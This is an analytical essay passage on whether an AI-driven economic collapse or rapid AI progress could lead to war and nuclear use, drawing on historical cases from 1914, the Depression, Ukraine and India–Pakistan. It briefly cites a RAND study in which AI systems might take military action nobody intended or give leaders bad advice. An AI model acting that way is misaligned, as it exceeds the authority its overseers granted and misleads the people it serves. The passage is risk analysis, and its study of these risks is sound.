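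Leeds and Davis (1997) studied 18 industrial democracies from 1952 to 1988 and found little relationship between a government's economic or electoral trouble and its readiness to start disputes. Chiozza and Goemans (2003), in *Peace through Insecurity*, even found that leaders became less likely to start an international crisis as their risk of losing office rose. Leaders who might soon lose office have good reason to avoid a crisis that could ensure their removal.

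Rivals might also avoid disputes with a government that seems to want one. A leader who wanted a crisis would then have fewer chances to start one, which would make diversion hard to detect. This could explain the weak statistical relationship, but it would also mean fewer wars.

Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands from Britain in April 1982 is the standard example of a diversionary war. The military government faced a deep recession and inflation above 100 percent, and its police had broken up a large protest in Buenos Aires three days before the invasion. Afterward, crowds that had denounced the generals cheered them. But *The Limits of Diversion* (Fravel 2010) examined this case and Turkey's 1974 invasion of Cyprus, and found little evidence that domestic trouble drove either decision.

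Britain's economic trouble may have mattered as well. To save money, the British government had announced in 1981 that it would withdraw its only naval patrol ship from the area, and Argentine officials took this as a sign that it wouldn't fight for the islands. Britain did fight, and Argentina's military government fell soon after its defeat. Britain's nuclear weapons had not deterred the attack, since no one expected Britain to use them over a small territory. The war stayed conventional, but it is evidence against the view that a desperate government would never attack a nuclear-armed state.

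China responded to a far worse disaster with both compromise and war. The famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to industrialise the country at great speed, killed tens of millions of people between 1959 and 1961. Over the next few years China compromised in border disputes with Burma, Nepal, Mongolia, Pakistan and others. Fravel has argued that Chinese leaders settled these disputes so they could concentrate on unrest at home. But in October 1962 China also attacked India. Indian soldiers had been moving into land that both countries claimed, and China's leaders thought India was taking advantage of their country's weakness.

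There is some evidence that economic trouble leads governments to use force on a small scale, but very little that it leads them to start major wars as a distraction. In an AI-driven collapse, leaders might have a convenient foreign enemy, because in most countries the companies blamed for job losses would be American or Chinese. But blaming a foreign company is much less risky for a leader than fighting its government, and most leaders would probably go no further than blame.

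### Lost trade and fear of losing more

The usual argument that trade prevents war is that countries at war generally stop trading with each other, so the more they trade, the more they stand to lose by fighting. If a collapse cuts the trade between two countries by half, both have less to lose by going to war.

Whether a loss of trade makes war more likely depends on which trade is lost. *Make Trade Not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2008) found that two countries were less likely to fight if they traded a lot with each other, but more likely if they traded a lot with the rest of the world, because each then depended less on the other. A global slump reduces both kinds of trade, so its overall effect on the risk of war is unclear.

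Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that expectations about future trade matter more for war and peace than the current level of trade. In his view, a country that depends on imports will stay peaceful as long as it expects to keep buying them. If it expects others to cut it off, it may try to seize what it needs while it still can. This is close to Fearon's commitment problem, because the dependent country acts out of fear of a worse peace later.

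Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 fits this argument well. Japan bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States, which froze Japanese assets in July and in effect stopped the sales. The Japanese navy had enough oil for less than two years. In December Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor and set out to capture the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. But the United States had imposed the embargo in response to Japanese conquests in China and Indochina, so pessimism about trade helps to explain why Japan attacked the United States but not why it was already at war.

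AI could create a new dependence of this kind. If a country's firms and public services had replaced many of their workers with AI systems that run on foreign computers, its government might fear losing access to them as Japan feared losing oil. Copeland was not writing about AI. War would also be a poor remedy, because AI companies and chip factories are much harder to capture and run than oilfields.

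### The Depression and the Second World War

Germany is the strongest historical case for link 3. The Nazi party won 2.6 percent of the vote in the May 1928 election and 37.3 percent in July 1932, when about 6 million Germans were registered as unemployed. President Hindenburg made Hitler chancellor in January 1933, and Germany invaded Poland in 1939.

That sequence doesn't prove that the slump caused the Nazi vote, since Germans had other grievances, including the peace terms of 1919. *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization* (Doerr, Gissler and colleagues, 2022) therefore compared German cities. In July 1931 the Danatbank, one of the country's largest banks, failed. Firms that had borrowed from it could no longer get credit and cut their wage bills. In cities with many such firms, the slump was therefore deeper than in otherwise similar cities, and Nazi support rose more.

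The effect was strongest in cities with a history of antisemitism. The bank's head, Jakob Goldschmidt, was Jewish, and Nazi propaganda blamed Jewish financiers for the crisis. Doerr and colleagues conclude that financial distress and existing prejudice reinforced each other. This is good evidence that an economic crisis can help a violent party gain support, and suggests the political result depends heavily on whom people already distrust.

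But Germany was an extreme case. The Nazi vote share rose fourteenfold, whereas Funke and colleagues found that the far-right vote share typically rises by about 30 percent after a financial crisis. Even then, most Germans voted for other parties, and Hitler took office because conservative politicians believed they could control him.

The Depression helped put Hitler in power, but he did not attack Poland until more than six years later, in 1939. By then rearmament had done much to revive the German economy, and there was almost no unemployment. If an AI-driven collapse followed the same path, the danger of war could be greatest long after the economy had recovered, and a study that covered only the first year or two after a slump would miss it.

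Japan's record is similar. In September 1931 army officers seized Manchuria without their government's permission, after falling silk prices had ruined many Japanese farmers. But Japan let its currency fall at the end of that year and recovered sooner than most countries. Its economy had been growing strongly for several years when it began its full-scale war against China in 1937. Mussolini had ruled Italy since 1922, so the Depression can't explain how he came to power, though Italy's invasion of Ethiopia came in 1935.

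Most countries went through the Depression without starting a war. Canada and the United States had similarly deep slumps. American voters elected Franklin Roosevelt, and from 1935 Congress passed laws meant to keep the country out of foreign wars. Most of Latin America defaulted on its debts and stayed at peace with its neighbours. Bolivia was an exception. Its tin exports had collapsed, and it fought Paraguay from 1932 to 1935 over a region that both wrongly believed to be rich in oil.

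The Depression may have done as much harm by weakening Germany's opponents. Britain and France put off military spending partly because they feared for their finances, which made it easier for Hitler to take territory without a fight. In the bargaining model, one state's poverty can tempt another to make demands even if the poor state does not want to attack anyone.

The Second World War therefore supports a limited version of link 3. Hitler would probably not have become chancellor without the Depression, so the slump may well have been necessary for the war in Europe, but it was far from sufficient. It had this effect in one large country where voters had lost faith in a young democracy and the political right wanted to overturn the last peace settlement. Germany also attacked countries without nuclear weapons, and a leader with the same aims today would take a far greater risk by invading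 a nuclear-armed state or one of its close allies.

### Why wars often begin in better times

Some historians think that, contrary to the usual argument, states are more likely to go to war when their economies are recovering than when they are in crisis. In 1938, the economist Alec Macfie compared wars between 1850 and 1914 with the business cycle and found that they tended to break out when a recovery was well under way. Geoffrey Blainey took up this finding in *The Causes of War* (1973), arguing that a government needs money and confidence to start a war and that a slump takes away both.

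Blainey's best-known claim is that wars usually begin when two countries disagree about their relative strength. Fearon points out that Blainey attributed much of that disagreement to national moods rather than to facts. In the $100 example, if a boom makes each side 90 percent sure of winning, war is worth $70 to each, and no division of the $100 can satisfy both. If a slump leaves each thinking it has only a 30 percent chance, war is worth $10 to each, and almost any settlement is better than fighting.

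An AI-driven collapse might not make governments so uniformly pessimistic. A state that controlled the leading AI companies could be confident while its rivals were bankrupt. They might still reach a settlement, since a pessimistic government is likely to give way. The worst case would be a confident state that expects its rival to give way and a rival that has decided that doing so would have unacceptable consequences.

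The 2008 financial crisis is the best recent test. Daniel Drezner observed in *The System Worked* (2014) that it produced no surge in wars between states, although many commentators had predicted one. He gives much of the credit to international cooperation. Central banks lent one another currency, governments spent heavily to support demand, and most of them avoided a trade war like that of the 1930s. The one notable war between states that year, between Russia and Georgia, began in August, a month before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, when Russia was still earning record oil revenue.

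This evidence is only partly reassuring, because 2008 wasn't an economic collapse of the kind link 1 requires. Governments reversed it fairly quickly, and the world economy was growing again by 2010. If cooperation prevented both a depression and the wars that might have followed, we can't infer that the world would have stayed peaceful without that cooperation.

Greece had an economic collapse that its government couldn't reverse. Output fell by about a quarter between 2008 and 2013, unemployment passed 27 percent, and Golden Dawn, a neo-Nazi party, entered parliament with about 7 percent of the vote. Greece also had an old territorial dispute with Turkey, but it cut its military budget sharply and the two countries did not go to war. Membership of the European Union and NATO probably helped keep the peace, because Greece needed loans from its European partners and would have lost them by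 attacking.

Venezuela had no such restraints, and its economy shrank by roughly three-quarters between 2013 and 2020. In December 2023 its president, Nicolás Maduro, held a referendum on annexing Essequibo, an oil-rich region that makes up about two-thirds of neighbouring Guyana. That looks like an attempt to divert attention from the crisis at home, but Venezuela didn't invade. By then its army was in poor condition, and Brazil had moved troops to the border.

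In these cases a collapse reduced a state's ability to fight at least as much as it increased its leaders' reasons for fighting. Link 3 is more plausible if a collapse brings an aggressive government to power and the economy then recovers enough to pay for a war. It is also plausible if the collapse weakens one rival and spares another. These conditions make the claim much narrower than the general one that misery leads to war.

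### Six ways AI could lead to war

AI could also contribute to a war without an economic collapse. *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (2025), by RAND researchers Burdette, Mueller, Mitre and Hoak, examines how this might happen.

One of the six is the diversionary argument. If AI produces economic and social upheaval, leaders might try to deflect people's frustration through aggression abroad. Two others concern the balance of power. A state that gains a large military or economic advantage from AI might see new opportunities to attack, and a state that fears falling behind might attack first. AI could also make aggression more appealing by reducing the human and material losses of war. The last two involve mistakes. AI might take military action that nobody intended, or give leaders bad advice.

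Most of these routes fit into Fearon's model. New weapons change the chance of victory, the fear of falling behind is a commitment problem, and lower losses from fighting narrow the range of settlements. Upheaval at home gives a leader a personal reason to fight. Only this last route requires a weak economy, and the balance-of-power routes could begin in an unusually strong one.

The researchers conclude that none of these developments is likely to trigger a major war directly. They argue that leaders usually try to manage crises rather than escalate them, that nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and that institutions and human oversight provide further protection. Past economic crises mostly support this conclusion. Argentina's invasion of the Falklands is an exception, but even then the generals expected to take the islands without a major war.

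That conclusion is compatible with the modest claim that AI raises the risk of war. An economic collapse could, for example, weaken some of these protections, since a government that can't pay its officials will find it harder to keep experienced diplomats and stay in contact with its rivals. Deterrence depends much less on the economy, because a country can stay poor for years and still keep some working missiles.

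### War from AI's success

*AI takeoff and nuclear war* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) describes a route to nuclear war that does not require economic failure. Cotton-Barratt uses "takeoff" to mean a period in which AI automates scientific and technological research, so that new technology, including weapons, arrives much faster than before. He uses Fearon's theory to examine how this would affect states' reasons for fighting.

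Commitment problems are central to his argument. Governments now keep many of their promises because they will have to deal with one another again, and a state that breaks a promise can expect punishment. If one state gets far enough ahead in AI, its rivals might lose the ability to punish it. It could promise not to use its advantage against them, but they could not enforce the promise. A state that was falling behind might therefore conclude that it should go to war before it became helpless.

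New technology could also favour whoever attacks first. Suppose that in Fearon's $100 example a state that attacks first wins 75 percent of the time. A surprise attack is then worth $55 to either state, so each would need at least that much from a settlement, and there is only $100 to divide. Fearon doubts that advantages this large have often caused wars. European leaders greatly overrated the benefits of striking first in July 1914, but even they didn't conclude that no settlement could prevent war. Cotton-Barratt worries that AI could create a larger advantage, for example by letting one side destroy the other's nuclear forces. A government that saw such a technology coming might attack before the technology was ready.

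Even if a peaceful settlement existed, leaders might not find it in time. Rapid change would give governments more secrets to keep and less experience to draw on. National pride might make them refuse an agreement that limited their sovereignty. A dictator who expected AI to replace the soldiers and officials he depended on might also worry less about a war being unpopular.

Cotton-Barratt gives no firm estimate of the risk, but he offers a simple reason for concern. Suppose we know only that AI will disrupt the present balance, and we think it is equally likely to divide the risk of nuclear war by ten or multiply it by ten. If the risk started at 1 in 1,000 a year (an invented figure), it would become either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100. The average of these is about 5 in 1,000, five times the original risk. This result depends on the assumption that the two outcomes are equally likely, which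 he presents as a rough outsider's view, not a finding.

Other researchers doubt that the military advantage would be so decisive. A paper in Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that governments can easily overstate the benefit of being first, because opponents adapt and because great-power wars are hard to win quickly even with perfect intelligence. Leaders who agreed would have less reason to attack early. But a leader who believed that a rival was about to become unbeatable would have a reason to attack even if that belief was wrong. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could even make the strategic balance more stable.

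Cotton-Barratt's route has some historical support. Before the First World War, German leaders feared that Russia's growing army would soon leave them at a disadvantage, which made them more willing to risk war in 1914. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon himself thinks the fear of decline usually combines with other causes. Even so, that fear is a better-supported cause of great-power wars than economic hardship, although none of the states Taylor studied had nuclear weapons.

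The two routes could also operate at once. AI might make one country rich and powerful while destroying jobs and tax revenue in another, leaving the second both poor and falling behind. If the second country attacked the first, we would have to ask whether it would have done so even if its rival had suffered the same slump.

The routes also need different remedies. Support for displaced workers would make unrest less likely and might keep extremists out of office, but it wouldn't reassure a government that feared a rival's new weapons. To reduce that danger, Cotton-Barratt proposes early agreements to share the power as well as the wealth that AI brings, and AI tools that could help states inspect one another's arms without exposing every secret. He thinks a lasting slowdown in AI progress would help, but he is wary of a temporary pause, because states might work in secret while it lasted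 or race ahead when it ended.

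## What mass mobilisation adds to the danger

Link 4 is the claim that a war between two states, which could stay small, may instead grow large and draw in a nuclear power. One way this could happen is through mass mobilisation, in which a state calls up its population and industry for war.

Mobilisation could also make war more likely. If governments expect the side that mobilises late to lose, each has a reason to mobilise early, which may leave diplomats too little time. A government facing mass unemployment might also want to rearm because it would create jobs in the armed forces and arms factories.

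### The timetables of 1914

In 1914 most of the great powers kept only part of their armies in uniform. To fight a major war they had to recall reservists, equip them and take them to the frontier by train, on schedules that staff officers had prepared in advance. Germany's schedule was the tightest. Germany expected to fight France and Russia at once, and its Schlieffen Plan depended on Russia mobilising slowly. Most of the German army would go west and defeat France in about six weeks, while a small force guarded the east.

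If Russia got a two-week head start, Germany would have only about four weeks to defeat France before it needed the troops fighting there in the east. Germany also could not mobilise and then wait, because its war plan required troops to attack the Belgian rail junction at Liège within days. Austria, by contrast, had mobilised several times in the previous decade without starting a general war.

Delay seemed so dangerous partly because people expected a short war. Van Evera's *Cult of the Offensive* (1984) describes a growing belief in Europe that attackers would have the advantage and win quickly. If governments had foreseen four years of trench warfare, they would have worried less about losing a few days.

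Taylor (1969), in *War by Timetable*, concluded that the First World War was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables". On this view, governments meant only to threaten one another, but their mobilisation plans turned the threats into war.

The events of late July partly fit this account. On 24 and 25 July Russia's leaders decided on secret preparations to speed up mobilisation. German intelligence found out, and on 28 July Helmuth von Moltke, the head of the German General Staff, warned that Germany's military position was getting worse by the day. On 29 July the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, learned that Russia had ordered a partial mobilisation against Austria. At three in the morning on 30 July he demanded that Austria, his ally, accept a negotiated settlement. But Russia ordered general mobilisation later that day, and Germany declared war on 1 August.

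Marc Trachtenberg of the University of California, Los Angeles, examines Taylor's argument in *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017). He thinks it is "largely correct" that Russia's mobilisation cut short a political process that might have produced an agreement. But he points out that the same military preparations had started that process. The Germans had assumed that Russia was bluffing, and Bethmann pressed Austria to negotiate only when he saw that Russia might be serious. So we can't assume that diplomats would have settled the crisis if nobody had mobilised.

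Russia's leaders also knew they were taking a risk, so they tried to hide their preparations. According to Turner's *Russian Mobilization 1914*, the French and Russian staffs knew the outline of the Schlieffen Plan, and it strongly influenced what they did.

Other historians give the timetables even less weight. Herwig (2020), in *The Marne, 1914*, writes that no government mentioned an inexorable timetable when it decided on war. Dale Copeland, responding to Trachtenberg, argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a local one because it feared Russia's growing strength. If so, the order in which the armies mobilised hardly matters, and the war had more to do with the commitment problem than with railway timetables.

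The timetables probably did not cause the war by themselves, but they left little time for leaders who had already accepted a high risk of war. Austria declared war on Serbia on 28 July, and a week later all five of Europe's main powers were fighting. This time pressure is enough to support part of link 4.

### Mobilisation between nuclear powers

Germany in 1914 feared that it would lose the war if it mobilised late. A state with a second-strike capability has less to fear, because it can threaten nuclear retaliation even if its army mobilises late. It might lose some territory, but probably not the whole country.

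After gunmen attacked India's parliament in December 2001, India moved roughly half a million soldiers towards the border, and Pakistan mobilised in response. India's main attacking forces needed about three weeks to get into position, which gave American diplomats time to press both governments to hold back. The armies faced each other for ten months but did not go to war. Indian planners later looked for ways to attack within days, which would leave much less time for diplomacy.

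An economic collapse could make mobilisation more dangerous again. A state without enough fuel or working trains would need longer to mobilise, so it would have to start earlier in a crisis, which might alarm its rival. The rival might also see an opportunity in the delay, as Germany did in Russia's slow mobilisation. Nuclear alerts can create a similar race over minutes or hours, but that danger doesn't depend on a mass army.

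### Rearmament as a response to unemployment

German national income fell by about a quarter between 1929 and 1932, and the Nazis campaigned on a promise of work and bread. In February 1933 Hitler told his ministers to judge every public job scheme by whether it helped rearmament. That June his government approved a military programme of 35 billion marks over eight years, when Germany's national income was 43 billion marks a year.

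The historian Adam Tooze argues in *The Wages of Destruction* that the Nazi regime put military spending first from the beginning. According to *Hitler's American dream*, a Times Higher Education review of the book, the military's share of national income rose from 1 percent in 1933 to 10 percent in 1935 and 20 percent in 1938. The government hid much of this spending from the published budget by paying arms firms with special bills, which banks held as investments.

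Economists disagree about how many jobs rearmament created. In *Bombers and Bread*, Chambon (2026) used a confidential list of firms that supplied the German air force. In 1933 these firms had 30 plants in 18 of Germany's 358 employment districts. He compared these districts with the others and estimated that air force contracts reduced the number of unemployed by about 6 for every 100 residents. Scaled up to all military spending, this effect would explain about 32 percent of the fall in German unemployment between 1932 and 1936.

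*Deficit spending in the Nazi recovery, 1933–1938* (2002) uses national data and finds that active government policy played only a minor role in the recovery. It argues that the Nazis deliberately held down private demand to free resources for arms. This may be compatible with Chambon's comparison of districts. Contracts could create many jobs near an aircraft factory, but comparing districts doesn't show how many jobs would have appeared elsewhere if the state had spent the money differently or not at all. Chambon describes his national figure as illustrative.

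Even if the higher estimate is right, unemployment doesn't explain why Germany rearmed. Germany was close to full employment by 1936, but the military's share of national income roughly doubled between 1935 and 1938. A government that only wanted jobs would have had no reason to do this. Hitler already wanted a large army. The slump made rearmament easier because it left workers and factories idle, and falling unemployment made the regime popular.

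A government that wants to create jobs can do so without buying weapons. *Military Keynesianism*, lecture notes from the University of Warwick, points out that any spending increase or tax cut can stimulate a depressed economy. In the United States, Roosevelt's government hired millions of unemployed people to build roads, schools and parks.

Rearmament would be a poor way to create jobs after an AI-driven collapse. Employment in Germany's aircraft industry rose from about 8,000 in mid-1933 to 127,000 at the end of 1937 because building aircraft took a lot of labour. If AI had replaced much of a country's workforce, it would probably do much of the work in arms factories too.

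A slump can still give leaders who want weapons a good excuse. The Kiel Institute's *Kiel Report 4* finds that military spending does no more harm in recessions than in booms, and recommends borrowing to pay for temporary increases. That advice is reasonable for a government that can borrow, but one in an economic collapse may not be able to.

### Russia's call-up and its paid recruits

Russia's war in Ukraine shows that a nuclear power can still need a large army. Russia's nuclear weapons discouraged NATO from joining the war, but it needed troops to hold Ukrainian territory. In September 2022, seven months after the invasion began, Russian troops were retreating in north-eastern Ukraine, and President Vladimir Putin called up 300,000 reservists. Protests broke out in many cities, and hundreds of thousands of men left the country.

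The government ended the call-up after about five weeks and then relied mainly on volunteers, who signed contracts for high pay. By summer 2024, the city of Moscow was offering a signing bonus of 1.9 million roubles, or about $22,000. A new recruit there could earn 5.2 million roubles in the first year, roughly five times the average Russian wage.

Unemployment in Russia was then below 3 percent, so a government can recruit a large army without mass unemployment. Many of the recruits came from poor regions, which suggests that hardship does make recruitment easier, but hardship wouldn't save a government much money. If 400,000 people enlisted each year and each received the 5.2 million roubles offered in Moscow, the total would be about 2.1 trillion roubles, or roughly 1 percent of Russia's output. Most recruits received less than that, so Russia would have saved less than 1 percent of output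 even if mass unemployment had allowed it to recruit them for nothing.

Equipping the recruits is much harder. According to The Republic of Agora (2025), the United States in 2022 produced only slightly more 155 mm artillery shells in a month than Ukraine fired in a day. Even Russia, which had kept its arms industry ready for a long war, couldn't produce enough, so it turned to North Korea for shells and Iran for drones. A country in an economic collapse would have plenty of recruits, but its factories might be unable to get credit or imported parts. Nazi Germany had similar trouble because it lacked the foreign currency to import enough raw materials.

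Full mobilisation also demands far more of an economy than the war in Ukraine does. In *How do we avoid the pitfalls of appeasement?*, Tooze writes that countries in the First World War commonly devoted 30 to 40 percent of their output to the war, whereas Russia's official military spending is far below 10 percent. A bankrupt state might get weapons from a richer ally, but the ally could then decide how long the state kept fighting.

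Mobilisation can also make a government less likely to use nuclear weapons. In the speech announcing Russia's 2022 call-up, Putin threatened to use every weapon available to defend what he called Russian territory. The new soldiers then helped stop the Ukrainian advance, which gave him a way to avoid defeat without nuclear weapons. But they also kept the war going, and a longer war has more chances to spread.

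### Drones and the need for soldiers

If drones replace soldiers, unemployment will matter even less to a state's ability to fight, but armies still need people. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) warns governments not to use unmanned weapons to justify deep cuts in troop numbers. The Belfer Center reports that autonomous systems in Ukraine became less effective from late summer 2024, as jamming and other defences improved.

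Drones might also shift mobilisation from people to factories. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes a RAND analysis in which 950 cheap drones defeat 300 advanced autonomous fighters, even though the fighters can destroy nine drones for each fighter lost. The figures fit Lanchester's square law, which calculates a force's strength by multiplying the quality of each aircraft by the square of their number. The fighters score 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones score 950², or 902,500.

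That rule assumes that every aircraft can attack any opponent, which is rarely true in real air combat. But if numbers matter this much, a state with working factories has a large advantage over one with millions of unemployed people. AI could give the same country both by replacing its workers while keeping its factories running. A poor country might also want robots. *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition* (Marcinek and Han, 2023) discusses the use of military robots as Russia rebuilds its forces with less money.

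RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation, examines whether autonomous weapons would make governments more willing to fight. Using a mathematical model of major powers confronting each other over a third country, it finds that the weapons could make war more likely by improving the chance of success, reducing the economic cost of fighting or increasing the political benefits. These effects are uncertain, and each would give America's competitors only a slightly greater incentive to use force.

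The dissertation separates the cost of mobilising from the cost of fighting. It recommends that the United States make mobilising cheaper, so that its commitment to defend another country is more credible. That makes sense if cheaper mobilisation helps a defender arrive before an attack. But if both sides could launch large numbers of drones within hours, a government would not have days to change its mind, as Bethmann did.

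The dissertation also found that robotic weapons had no significant effect on Russian public support for a hypothetical military intervention, which is some evidence against the idea that people more readily support a war if machines do the fighting. But the reaction to the 2022 call-up shows that Russians cared a great deal about having to fight themselves. Drones might therefore reduce resistance to a war that had already begun, even if they didn't increase support for starting one.

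### Whether a nuclear war requires mobilisation

India and Pakistan fought their four-day conflict of May 2025 with the forces they already had, without mass mobilisation. A war between nuclear powers could likewise become extremely dangerous long before new recruits finished training. It could also spread if an ally intervened or an attack hit the wrong country.

Mobilisation is therefore one possible way for link 4 to happen, and counting it as an extra step would make the whole chain look less likely than it is. Economic collapse also does little to make mobilisation easier, because a collapsed economy supplies plenty of soldiers but few of the weapons they need.

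## How a conventional war could turn nuclear

Link 5 is the claim that nuclear use becomes more likely if a nuclear power is fighting a large war. Few people would dispute it, since a government at peace has little reason to consider using nuclear weapons. It is harder to know how much a war raises the risk, and whether an economic collapse raises it further.

A war could turn nuclear in three main ways. A leader who is losing could decide to use a nuclear weapon. Conventional attacks could damage a country's nuclear forces and frighten its government into using the rest. Or a government could believe a false warning of nuclear attack because it is already at war.

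### A leader who is losing

Deliberate first use of nuclear weapons would probably begin with a defeat on the battlefield. An army retreats until the enemy threatens something its leader considers vital, such as the capital. The leader puts nuclear forces on alert and hopes the enemy will stop. If it keeps advancing, the leader might fire one or two small nuclear weapons at its troops to show a willingness to go further. The enemy then has to choose between stopping and retaliating.

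During the Cold War, NATO planned to use nuclear weapons if it was losing a conventional war, because it doubted that its armies could hold West Germany against a Soviet invasion. Pakistan has a similar plan today. It built the nuclear-capable Nasr missile, which has a range of only about 60 kilometres, to stop Indian troops who have crossed the border.

A leader may gain from using nuclear weapons first even if the country doesn't. Suppose losing a war would do 20 units of harm to the country and 100 to its leader, because his own generals would kill him. Using a nuclear weapon has a 20 percent chance of ending the war with no harm to anyone, and an 80 percent chance of starting a nuclear exchange that does 1,000 units of harm to the country and 100 to the leader, who would die in it. The expected harm to the country is 800 if he uses the weapon and 20 if he accepts defeat. The expected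 harm to the leader is 80 if he uses it and 100 if he accepts defeat. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection.

The wars that nuclear powers have lost are a poor guide to what a leader would do if his own survival depended on the result. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan without using nuclear weapons, but in neither war was an enemy advancing on Washington or Moscow.

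An economic collapse makes deliberate first use more likely mainly by weakening a state's conventional forces, because a state with fewer working tanks and aircraft runs out of non-nuclear options sooner. In 1982 the Soviet Union promised never to use nuclear weapons first. Russia dropped that promise in November 1993, when it could barely pay its soldiers. In a 1999 exercise its forces practised limited nuclear strikes after their conventional defences had failed. NATO's expansion and its bombing of Yugoslavia also alarmed Moscow in those years, but Russia's reliance on nuclear weapons grew largely because the rest of its military had decayed. This is probably the best historical evidence that economic collapse affects link 5, although it concerns plans rather than actual use.

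A collapse also makes a leader more likely to fear overthrow. That fear raises the risk of nuclear use only if he is fighting a war at the same time, since nuclear weapons are no use against protesters. His officers would still have to obey him, and they might not if they expected him to fall within days.

Economic harm is even part of Pakistan's stated nuclear policy. Khalid Kidwai, the general who ran its nuclear planning, told two Italian physicists in 2002 that Pakistan might use nuclear weapons if India conquered much of its territory, destroyed much of its army or air force, strangled its economy or destabilised it politically. Kidwai wanted to deter India, so he had a reason to make the list long. He was also describing harm done by India, so an AI-driven collapse would count only if Pakistan's leaders blamed India for it, which they might do after a cyberattack on their banks.

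AI could also make a weak state weaker on the battlefield. Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood* raises the possibility that autonomous weapons will change the conventional military balance and tempt countries that fall behind to resort to nuclear weapons. A country that had lost its tax revenue to AI would struggle to buy autonomous weapons.

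### Conventional attacks on nuclear forces

Inadvertent escalation is nuclear use that follows from conventional military actions not meant to provoke it. The political scientist Barry Posen developed the idea in *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), partly by studying the US Navy's plans for a war with the Soviet Union. The Navy intended to hunt Soviet submarines in the Barents Sea, including some that carried the missiles that gave the Soviet Union its second-strike capability. Each missile submarine sunk would leave Soviet leaders less able to retaliate. They couldn't be sure that an American nuclear attack wouldn't follow, so they might fire their remaining missiles before losing them too.

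An air campaign could cause the same fear. Before bombing an army, an air force usually destroys the radars that guide the enemy's air defences. If those radars also detect nuclear bombers, the enemy loses some of its ability to see a nuclear attack coming. It might then move its missiles out of their bases to protect them, which looks very much like getting ready to fire them.

James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment argues in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) that this danger has grown because states increasingly use the same satellites and communications for conventional and nuclear operations. American early-warning satellites, for example, can also detect conventional missiles and help shoot them down. An enemy firing such missiles would have a good military reason to disable the satellites, even if it did not intend to start a nuclear war. The United States would then lose part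 of its ability to detect a nuclear attack and might conclude that one was coming. China's DF-26 missile can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so an American pilot who destroyed a launcher might not know whether its missile was nuclear.

An economic collapse could make this happen faster by leaving a state with fewer weapons to lose. Suppose a state has 60 mobile missile launchers, an enemy destroys 5 percent of the remaining launchers each day, and the government panics when only 20 are left. It reaches that point in about three weeks. If poverty has already cut the force to 30 launchers, it gets there in eight days, which leaves diplomats much less time to stop the war. Russia's missile submarines patrolled regularly in the Soviet period but reportedly made no patrols in 2002, and submarines are much easier to destroy in port than at sea.

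AI surveillance that could find the weapons might have a similar effect before anyone attacked them. According to a World Economic Forum article (2018), a state that felt exposed would try to restore the balance. A poor state would have fewer safe ways to do so.

The war in Ukraine is some evidence against this theory. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged one of Russia's early-warning radars, and in June 2025 they destroyed bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, even though its published policy had since 2020 listed attacks that undermine its nuclear forces among the possible grounds for using them. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no reason to see the attacks as the start of a nuclear strike, and it still had hundreds of missiles that the drones couldn't reach. The same attacks by the United States would have been far more dangerous.

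### A false alarm during a war

Even if a warning system is equally accurate in peace and war, its false alarms are much more dangerous in war because a government is more likely to believe them. Suppose a system catches 99 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. In peacetime, a government might put the chance of an attack on any given day at 1 in 10 million, so an alarm would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being real. If a war raises that estimate to 1 in 1,000, the same alarm would have about an even chance of being real.

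These figures are invented, but they show why a sensible officer might dismiss an alarm in one year and believe it in another. In September 1983, a Soviet computer reported incoming American missiles. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes how the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead of an attack. Relations were very bad, but the two countries weren't fighting. If American bombs had been falling on Soviet bases that week, his decision would have been much harder.

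False alarms may also become more frequent in a crisis. On 28 October 1962, near the end of the Cuban missile crisis, American radar operators reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. When nothing exploded, they found that a test tape had been running just as a satellite came over the horizon. They were watching Cuba only because of the crisis, using a hurriedly redirected radar that was not designed for the task.

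In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. It carried no warhead, killed nobody and led only to diplomatic protests. If this had happened while the two countries were exchanging missiles in May 2025, Pakistan would have had no reason to think it was an accident. It might not have treated the missile as nuclear, but it would have been unlikely to believe India's explanation.

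An economic collapse affects false alarms mostly through the war. Poverty can also matter directly if it removes a second source of warning. In the wartime example, if a second, independent system with the same error rates stays silent, the chance of a real attack falls from about 50 percent to about 1 percent. A state that can't afford to replace its satellites loses this check. As Podvig argues, commanders may trust a decaying system less, but they would also have less evidence to rule out an attack. When the Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995 ended harmlessly, Russia still had its satellites and expected no war.

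### Wars that stayed conventional

None of these routes has led to nuclear use, although nuclear powers have fought each other several times. In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and dozens of soldiers died in two battles. China had tested a nuclear bomb in 1964 but had few means of delivering one to Moscow. In August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear sites. Fearing a Soviet attack, Chinese leaders left Beijing in October, but by then the two governments had agreed to talks.

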